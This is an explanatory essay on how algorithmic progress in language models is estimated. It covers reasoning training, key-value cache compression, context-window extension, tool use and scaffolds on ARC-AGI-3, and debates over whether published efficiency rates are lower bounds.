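In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of a model with 7 billion parameters or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. These models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning did work on models with 32 billion parameters or more. But size wasn't the only factor. DeepSeek later raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version.

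In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of pre-training in chess, where experiments take little enough compute to repeat many times. They pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, using $6.5 \times 10^{16}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. They then fine-tuned the models to list possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

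Across 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning, they found that

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

described the results well, as long as a model was not close to its maximum score. Here $R$ is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, $L$ is the loss after pre-training, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The function $g$ gives the improvement from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It rises with the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, with the number of pre-training tokens $T$. More pre-training therefore gave a model a better score after reinforcement learning and also made further reinforcement learning more productive.

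For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning therefore rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Reinforcement learning on a weakly pre-trained model brought limited gains. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

This suggests that the gain from reasoning training varies with scale. Anson Ho similarly suggested, in a review of software progress for Epoch AI, that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it then. The chess results complicate the idea of a simple compute threshold, because reinforcement learning helped the largest chess models even though they used about a sixtieth of GPT-2's training compute. The gain probably depends on how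 often the model already succeeds at the task, and a model trained only on chess reaches a given success rate at chess with much less compute than a model trained on the whole internet.

The chess experiments also offer evidence on whether reasoning training creates new abilities or makes existing ones easier to use. Shen and colleagues measured a model's chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning barely changed this chance for all but the smallest model, and extra pre-training often raised it more. This suggests that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning is saved inference compute, because the trained model solves in one attempt what it could already solve in several. On hard puzzles, however, the training sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had previously rated below 5%. It also made some wrong moves more likely,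 which partly explains why the chance of success in 16 attempts hardly improved.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone*, from the news outlet Transformer. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

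The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how much a model should improve with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least that well, so it wasn't evidence that pre-training had stopped working. But by 2025 there were cheaper ways to improve models. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, which he called a "big disaster" from the company's perspective.

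Yafah Edelman and colleagues argued in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI chose to scale post-training on a smaller model. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less.

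They illustrated this with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning techniques, the same $2 million of post-training might reach the same performance after only $20 million of pre-training, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million, or about ninefold. They based the saving on the same kind of estimate as Ho and Berg's, and warned that it relies on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

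OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, but Edelman and colleagues think it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a bigger model, because the model has to write every practice answer, and scaling it up takes many experiments and a lot of good training problems. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic's stronger coding models. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, which matters more when answers are long, but the researchers aren't sure how much this influenced the decision.

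Their comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Some of the compute apparently saved on training may therefore have gone to research.

The saving was also partly a one-time opportunity, because developers could scale post-training cheaply only while they were spending little on it. Edelman and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training compute for reasoning could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a $2 million post-training stage would cost $20 million after four months, as much as a $20 million pre-training run, and $200 million after eight. After that, tripling post-training would nearly triple the whole budget. For this reason, they expected GPT-6 to use more training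 compute than GPT-4.5. Checking that forecast would require a credible compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

### Has an ordinary model caught up?

If reasoning training is worth ten times the compute, an ordinary model with ten times the compute should match a reasoning model. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this in 2026, and the leading developers now use reasoning training so widely that there are few large ordinary models left to test. The best evidence is older. These are the scores that Guo and colleagues reported, in percent, for three models they treated as ordinary and two reasoning models:

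| Test | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched both reasoning models on software problems. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking each attempt takes a long time. The gap on GPQA was modest, and a larger ordinary model could plausibly have closed it. No ordinary model came close on the AIME, and Ho and Berg found that ordinary models were improving only slowly on the practice version.

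Even the 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3 may overstate what ordinary models can do. According to Ho and Berg, DeepSeek had partly distilled V3 from an earlier reasoning model. Guo and colleagues also found that the web pages in V3's pre-training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. As more worked solutions from reasoning models appear online, it will become harder to find a new model that has learned nothing from them.

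Comparing two models with equal pre-training compute would help only partly. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, an online post, gives about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for both Kimi K2, which it describes as a non-reasoning model, and a later version of R1. Comparing them would show how much better the reasoning model is with that much compute, though other differences between the two companies' methods would also affect the result. It wouldn't show how much more compute K2 would need to catch up, which is what the compute-equivalent gain measures.

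Reasoning training improved efficiency by a factor of roughly 10 on GPQA and MATH for early reasoning models, including the effect of their longer answers. The training alone gave a factor of about 3. The factor is near 1 for creative writing and probably well above 10 for the AIME, but any specific AIME figure would depend on extrapolating far beyond the scores that ordinary models had reached. Byrnes put reasoning training among the changes that aren't really quantifiable as efficiency. That seems right for competition mathematics, where there is no curve for ordinary models at comparable scores, but too strong for GPQA, where such scores were already within reach of ordinary models.

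## Long context and tool use

Reasoning models write long answers, and they can use the earlier part of an answer only if it still fits in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) gives window sizes of 512 tokens for the original transformer of 2017, 2,048 for GPT-3 in 2020 and a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024. Longer windows required several innovations, and estimates of training efficiency capture very little of their value.

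### Why memory limited the window

A transformer relates tokens to one another through attention. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. To avoid recomputing the old keys and values for every new token, the software stores them in a key-value cache.

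The cache grows with every token:

$$\text{bytes} = 2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{heads} \times \text{numbers per head} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because the software stores both keys and values. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) trained a small language model with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value. At two bytes per number, each token adds 24,576 bytes. A window of 128,000 tokens would need 3.1 gigabytes per conversation, about eight times the memory needed for the model's 192 million parameters.

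The cache also slows generation, because the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token. Writing another 1,000 tokens at that length means moving about 3 terabytes. According to Shazeer, chips can do arithmetic up to a hundred times faster than they can fetch data from memory, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused.

### Shrinking the cache

Shazeer's solution, multi-query attention, keeps separate queries for each head but shares one set of keys and values across all heads. With 8 heads the cache shrinks eightfold, to about 0.4 gigabytes in the example. In a translation model with the same dimensions, the time to produce one token for a batch of 1,024 sentences fell from 47 to 3.9 milliseconds. The language model's perplexity rose slightly, from 29.9 to 30.2.

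Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which small groups of heads share keys and values. They converted an existing model, Google's T5 XXL, by averaging the heads in each group and then training for another 5% of the original compute:

| Attention in T5 XXL | Seconds per example | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head (the original) | 1.51 | 47.2 |
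| Grouped-query, 8 groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Grouping recovered most of the lost quality and kept most of the speed. Ainslie and colleagues also found that multi-query models could be unstable during fine-tuning on long inputs, while the grouped version appeared stable.

DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache by storing one short list of numbers for each token instead of every head's keys and values. The model produces this list by multiplying the token's internal state by a learned matrix, and other learned matrices expand it when the keys and values are needed. Position information doesn't survive this compression well, so the software also stores a small extra key that carries it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance as comparable to ordinary multi-head attention with a much smaller cache, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key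 Innovative Techniques* (2025) credits the method with better performance.

According to *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), latent attention has the drawback of needing custom low-level code and a non-standard setup for running the model. The same paper describes a newer design, multi-matrix factorization attention, that keeps the cache small but substantially increases the operations needed for training, so it would count as a step backward if measured in training FLOP.

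### Stretching a model trained on short text

A small cache doesn't help if the model produces nonsense beyond the length it trained on. Most current models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its query and key through angles proportional to that position. In the standard setup, the fastest pairs complete a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 63,000. If a model has trained only on passages of 4,000 tokens, its slow pairs have never completed a turn, and at position 50,000 they are at angles that didn't occur in training.

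An early fix divided every position by the same factor, so a 16-fold stretch gave token 64,000 the position of token 4,000. This also slowed the fast pairs, which the model uses to tell the order of neighboring words. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method broke down at a stretch of around eightfold.

YaRN treats each pair according to its speed. For a model with an original window of 4,000 tokens, it leaves pairs unchanged if they complete a turn in fewer than about 128 tokens. It slows pairs that take more than about 4,000 tokens by the full stretch factor, and it blends the two rules for pairs in between. It also slightly sharpens the attention scores. The developer then fine-tunes the model briefly on long documents.

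Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend the context window of Meta's Llama 2 from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, with fine-tuning on less than about 0.1% of the original amount of data. This took 384 hours of chip time for the 7-billion-parameter version. They reported that an earlier method took 6,400 hours to extend a model of the same size to about 100,000 tokens. Extending DeepSeek's much larger V3 to 128,000 tokens took relatively more compute, but still only 119,000 of the model's 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 4%.

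### Why short passages miss the gain

The historical estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used perplexity on Wikipedia articles and an older text collection. On a passage of a few thousand tokens, a model with a 128,000-token context window scores the same as an otherwise identical model with a 4,000-token window, because the passage fits in both.

A model may score slightly worse on short tests after its context window is extended. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 43.8% to 41.7% on MMLU, and the 13-billion-parameter version fell from 55.8% to 51.9%. Peng and colleagues, who extended both models, call this loss minimal. Multi-query attention raised perplexity by 1%, which the field would make up in about five weeks if perplexity falls 10% a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Shazeer calculated that multi-query attention takes the same order of arithmetic operations as standard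 multi-head attention, so its roughly twelvefold speedup doesn't count as a gain in FLOP.

Peng and colleagues tested the extended-context 7-billion-parameter model on ten long mathematical documents. Its perplexity fell steadily as they gave it more of the text, from 3.56 with 8,000 tokens to 2.37 with 128,000. The last doubling, from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, lowered perplexity by only about 3%, because nearby text is usually enough to predict the next word. But the same doubling can determine whether the model can answer a question about a clause on the first page of a long contract.

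In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives these techniques their own category and calls them very important, but he couldn't find a reference that quantifies their value. He doubts that it could be as high as a hundredfold. He was also puzzled that Gundlach and colleagues could account for the whole historical trend while leaving out long context. A simple explanation is that, if tests on short passages barely capture the techniques' benefits, the techniques contributed almost nothing to the trend being explained.

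Long context probably also contributed to gains that researchers attribute to reasoning training. Epoch AI observes that longer responses raise demand for long-context inference, and that reinforcement learning on tasks with rare rewards needs many long attempts. DeepSeek's experimental R1-Zero improved when its developers raised the maximum answer length, which would have required much more memory without a compact cache.

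### The length a model accepts and the length it uses well

The longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025, with a 90% interval of 10 to 50, according to Epoch AI. To find out how much of that length was usable, Epoch took two benchmarks, one on understanding stories and one on retrieving a particular passage from a long conversation, and fitted a line to each model's accuracy as the input grew. It then estimated the length at which accuracy would fall to 80%. These are some of the results, rounded:

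| Model | Release | Tokens accepted | Tokens at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 200,000 | 3,700 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

The top models' usable context length rose more than 250-fold in nine months. A model's advertised window was a poor guide to its usable length. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 two days apart, and o3 could use about 50 times as much text as GPT-4.1, even though its advertised window was a fifth the size. One likely reason is that o3 is a reasoning model.

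The 877,000-token figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is an extrapolation, because the story benchmark stops at 192,000 tokens. It also depends on an easy version of the retrieval test, with one distracting passage. With seven, the same model stayed above 80% only for inputs of 8,000 tokens. Epoch's interval for the annual growth in usable length runs from 200-fold to 20,000-fold, so the data show little more than that usable length is growing.

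In tests from 2026, models could still accept far more text than they could use well. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave AI agents tasks with increasingly long descriptions of their surroundings. Most models solved over 70% of the tasks at 8,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 96%, but accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. At the longer lengths, the frontier models were two to three times as accurate as the open ones. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at 128,000 tokens. The closed frontier models did quite well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

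Model size also seems to affect retrieval. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on the retrieval benchmark and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3%, although Luna nearly matched Sol on most other tests.

Extra context can hurt performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a set of software repair tasks fell from 29% with 32,000 tokens of supplied material to 3% with 256,000. It recommends keeping large tool outputs in files outside the context window, where the agent can look them up as needed.

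Price also limits the use of long contexts. Anthropic said in March 2024 that its Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, but it initially offered 200,000. It dropped its surcharge for long inputs only in March 2026, when, as Willison noted, OpenAI still charged more beyond 272,000 tokens and Google beyond 200,000.

### How a model learns to call a tool

A language model produces only text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to run a search or a program. The prompt lists the available tools and the format for calling them. When the model writes a call in that format, the scaffold stops the model, runs the search or the code, and pastes the result into the context window. The model then continues with the result as part of its input.

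A model has to learn when a tool call is worth making and what to ask for. OpenAI trained WebGPT partly on recordings of people browsing the web. Toolformer had a language model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. The model then trained on that text. Developers can also use the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1 and give the model tools during its practice attempts. The reward still depends only on the final answer, so searches that lead to right answers become more common.

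As with reasoning training, these techniques may work only once a model reaches a certain size. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer among the techniques that are effective only in large enough models.

### A question that no amount of pre-training answers

Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2025, and someone asks which of 16 teams won a tournament in March 2026. If the teams were evenly matched, the best prediction from that text gives each team a probability of 1/16, so the model will name the winner 6.25% of the time, and its average loss on the answer can't fall below $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. If some teams were stronger, a larger model might forecast better, but only as well as the training text allows. With a search engine, the model can find the answer in one call.

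The compute-equivalent gain of search on this question is undefined, because the third step of the calculation requires a training run that cannot exist. Training on text from 2026 would work, but that would add new data, not more compute on the old data. The gain on a whole benchmark therefore depends on how many such questions it includes. If they make up a tenth of the test, a model without search can score little more than 90%, and the calculated gain from search becomes extremely large near that ceiling.

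A model can do some tasks that involve things newer than its training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, because it could learn what it needed by playing.

Arithmetic is different because its rules appear many times in the training text, and a model can apply them to numbers it has never seen. Extra pre-training compute therefore helps, as it did for the largest PaLM on school mathematics, and so does extra inference compute spent writing out the steps. Both can substitute for a calculator, but the calculator uses far less compute. A model the size of GPT-J uses about 12 billion operations to write a single token, while a calculator needs only a handful to multiply two numbers. Toolformer's gain of over 20 on mathematics is therefore a meaningful but rough estimate of the compute saved.

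Most real uses of search fall between these two cases. A large model may have learned an obscure fact from 2015 that a small one has to look up, so more training can replace some searches, but not searches of private documents or yesterday's news.

### The same model in two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, reports that people can solve all of the games. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on the same private set of games.

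The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and between actions it keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's own interface. It retains the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and, when the conversation gets long, replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs, with the costs rounded here to the nearest thousand dollars:

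| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each action, but with the Provider Adapter it hardly did. Using the adapter with no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times as fast and used about half as many tokens on the games that Astra solved with both harnesses.

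OpenAI had found the cause two months earlier, with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

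ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, where it could write and run code. Astra built its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this scaffold as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people it tested had no code interpreter. Astra's best score without running code was already 99.9%, so running code could hardly have raised it.

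Other harnesses appear to have had similar effects on other models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's own test. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

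### Does a better scaffold count as algorithmic progress?

Compaction should count as algorithmic progress under the broad definition, which is improvement in the methods developers use to build AI systems. It is such a method, and it raised the score of an unchanged model while lowering the cost. If a better optimizer counts, then in principle a better way of managing the context window should too.

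The 37 points between Astra's two best scores are still a poor measure of progress, because nothing improved between the two runs. OpenAI says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, already work this way. The Standard harness withheld reasoning that the model had learned to rely on. Part of the difference therefore corrects a score that was too low, and the progress itself happened when OpenAI developed these techniques. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness anyway, since it tests every company's model under the same conditions.

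Comparing models over time requires running them in the same scaffold. TNW admits that it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. Measuring progress in scaffolds would instead require running one model in the best scaffold of each year. Because the Standard harness is minimal by design, using it as the best scaffold of an earlier year would exaggerate the gain.

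This gain can't be expressed as training compute either. No model has come close to scoring 99.9% in the Standard harness, so it isn't known how large a training run that would take. Davidson and colleagues also had too little data to convert the gain from Parsel into compute. Parsel, a scaffold that breaks a programming task into small functions and tests combinations of them, solved 75% more problems than sampling answers directly from the model.

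It makes sense to leave scaffolds out of estimates of training efficiency and to state that they were left out. Forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do have to include scaffolds, because Opus 5 would rank far behind Astra on the Standard harness but, if the vendor's figure is right, does about as well on these games with a suitable scaffold.

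## Whether the standard estimates are lower bounds

If estimates of training efficiency leave out scaffolds and barely register long context, then algorithmic progress would seem to be faster than they suggest. The argument goes like this:

1. The standard estimates record only savings in the compute needed to reach levels that earlier models had already reached.
2. Some innovations are valuable for other reasons, for example because they let a model search the web.
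3. That extra value is positive, and the estimates don't already include it.
4. Total algorithmic progress is therefore greater than the estimates.

The conclusion also assumes that the published figures don't overstate the compute savings, which the list omits. If the compute needed for a given score really falls twofold a year but the published estimate is tenfold, total progress could be less than tenfold even if new abilities add a great deal.

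### What the original studies claim

Hernandez and Brown made a version of this argument about their 44-fold figure for AlexNet. AlexNet was more accurate than any earlier system, but the figure includes only savings that came after it, not however much compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up its predecessors. They also argued that scaling up DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, until it matched DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did.

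They concluded that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the savings they could observe, and might represent a gain of 100 times or more. Every task they measured had attracted heavy investment and shown obvious progress, so they weren't sure how well their figure represented AI in general, but they thought this mattered less than the omission of new capabilities.

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues present their 8.4-month halving time as a measure of progress in pre-training, not as a lower bound. But they think they may have underestimated the transformer's contribution. Their model gives it a compute-equivalent gain of about 7, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46. The transformer may also have given developers a convenient way to use much more compute, which that figure wouldn't include.

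The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits algorithmic advances with both new capabilities and greater efficiency, but its figure of 2- to 6-fold a year covers only efficiency. In one of its examples, which supports the second premise, models became much better at adding large numbers when users prompted them to work step by step, whereas scaling hadn't brought gradual improvement. The report doesn't call its figure a lower bound, and it warns that efficiency estimates are highly uncertain.

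### Three meanings of "lower bound"

People who call an estimate a lower bound may mean that it covers only pre-training. If pre-training becomes three times as efficient each year and better post-training multiplies that by a further factor, the total is more than three as long as that factor is more than one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has put the post-training factor at about 3 a year, which would make the total about 9, but Anthropic called the estimate informal and gave no reasoning. The factor is uncertain, but after the arrival of reasoning training it is hard to believe that it is one or less. This argument doesn't apply to Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, which already includes post-training.

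A single compute-equivalent gain, such as Toolformer's "over 20", can also be called a lower bound, but only for one technique on a few tests. Getting a yearly rate from such figures would require knowing how many comparable techniques arrive each year and how much their gains overlap. The bound on one technique is therefore very weak evidence of whether the overall rate is more than 3 or 10.

The most ambitious version of the lower-bound claim is that the yearly rates are too low because they leave out new abilities. This is the claim in the four-step argument, and it would apply even to an estimate that covered all training compute.

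### What the estimates already include

The first premise is accurate for direct comparisons such as the AlexNet study and Scher's analysis of catch-up, which can measure progress at a given performance level only after some model has reached it. It is less accurate for statistical estimates that pool models at many levels. If a new model sets a record on an existing benchmark with less compute than the fitted curve predicts, it raises the estimated rate before anyone has matched it. These estimates still leave out abilities that their benchmarks don't test.

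The second premise is secure, as web search and image input show.

On the third premise, the extra value is presumably positive. When Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context window, its scores on short tests fell slightly. A researcher relying on those tests would record a small loss, but developers accept it because they value the longer window more.

It is less clear whether the estimates already include the extra value. Recent catch-up estimates, including Scher's, cover reasoning models, so multiplying his median rate of 16-fold a year by the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training would count much of that gain twice.

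Even the older perplexity estimates may include some of the value of longer context. Ho and colleagues didn't control for the length of text that each model could use when predicting the next word. Their rough calculation, based on published results on how loss falls with context length, suggested that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Some of the gain from longer contexts could therefore be included in the 8.4-month figure. That figure mostly leaves out the ability to answer questions about a very long document, which Ho and colleagues suggest studying separately.

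### Errors that make progress look faster

The unstated assumption is the weakest part of the argument, most clearly in the case of distillation, where the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A company that can use someone else's model as the teacher does save compute, but one that had to train both models would not.

Shah's objection that developers tune their models to benchmarks applies to the other estimates too. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast rates, because models generalize to some extent. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who forecast AI progress, have lowered their estimates of software progress partly because of this tuning.

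Estimates based only on training compute are also too high, because they count the whole gain from reasoning models as a saving in compute, even though these models use more compute at inference.

The AlexNet study contains errors in both directions. Its 44-fold gain is overstated because it counts only the final training run of EfficientNet, the most efficient network in the comparison, and omits the automated search that partly produced its design. But the gain is also understated, because only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. The later networks were designed for higher accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown counted each one's training only until it passed AlexNet, so more tuning for that level could only have increased the gain. They also ignored savings from lower-precision arithmetic.

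### Byrnes's tenfold

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes guesses that core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. That is at most about 30% a year, far below the published rates. He allows a factor of up to 3 for mixture of experts, less than 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for whatever they left out, which multiply to about 9. He had previously guessed a factor of 3 to 5.

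Byrnes thinks the 8-month halving time is mostly an artifact of scale because, as Gundlach and colleagues argued, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Developers who only increase their budgets therefore appear to be improving their algorithms.

Byrnes is also skeptical of Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, which would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Allowing for slower progress in the earlier years, he lowers the total to at least 3,000-fold, which he still finds incredible. He suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then fall to 40% when it buys more chips and connecting them causes delays. If its engineers restore the figure to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. An outsider who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would then count the same gain twice by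 adding the company's figure.

The tenfold figure conflicts less with the published rates than it seems to, because it covers only one of Byrnes's categories. He puts better data in another category, whereas the standard estimates include it. If Ho is right that data explains most of the measured progress, core algorithms could have improved slowly while the training compute needed for a given capability fell rapidly. Ho also finds rates of 10-fold a year hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times as efficient, yet their designs don't look that different.

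Ho partly accepts the argument about scale but is wary of how far Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their small experiments. He adds in his review for Epoch AI that capabilities improved over the year before he wrote, even though training compute barely grew. Scaling up old innovations can't explain that improvement.

A developer using transformers saves more compute with a 2025 budget than with a 2018 budget. The standard estimate can be right about that saving, but the artifact can still make it misleading about how much researchers have recently invented.

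Byrnes more or less accepts the first three premises but rejects the conclusion, because he thinks the efficiency figures are too high even though they miss important innovations.

### When some labs have better methods than others

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how differences in the quality of developers' methods at a given date could affect Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. The data don't show this quality, and it may influence how much compute a developer uses.

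If the developers with the most compute in any given year also have the best methods, researchers who can't observe the methods will attribute the methods' benefits to compute. They will then overestimate how much compute helps, attribute too little of the improvement over time to better methods, and underestimate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the least compute have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high.

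A simple example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose compute budgets grow fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Within a given year, a developer with ten times the compute has methods that are $10^{\rho}$ times as efficient. If performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, fitting it to compute and date gives an apparent yearly improvement in methods of

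$$\frac{12^{\,1/(1+\rho)}}{4}.$$

When $\rho$ is zero, the estimate is 3, which is correct. When $\rho$ is 0.2, meaning that a tenfold larger budget goes with methods 1.6 times as efficient, the estimate falls to 2.0. When $\rho$ is −0.2, it rises to 5.6.

In Whitfill's simulation, the error reached a factor of four in either direction. He also applied experimental results to the estimate by Ho and colleagues and reported "weak evidence" in *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that it is nine times too high. If this means the growth rate is nine times slower, as Ho interprets it, the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve about every six years instead of every 8.4 months, an improvement of roughly 12% a year. Ho called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

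The usual error bars don't cover this possibility. The published version of the paper by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the halving time, and even 22 months is far shorter than six years. Still, the ninefold correction is speculative. In the same year, Whitfill and two coauthors made another statistical estimate, which Ho lists as threefold a year with an interval of 2 to 40.

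### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did allow for differences between developers. They assembled 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of training compute $C$. They then fitted

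$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures each company's "secret sauce", and the last term covers everything particular to a model. Dividing any of these terms by $\beta$ converts it to orders of magnitude of compute, so a period effect $\delta$ is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{\delta/\beta}$.

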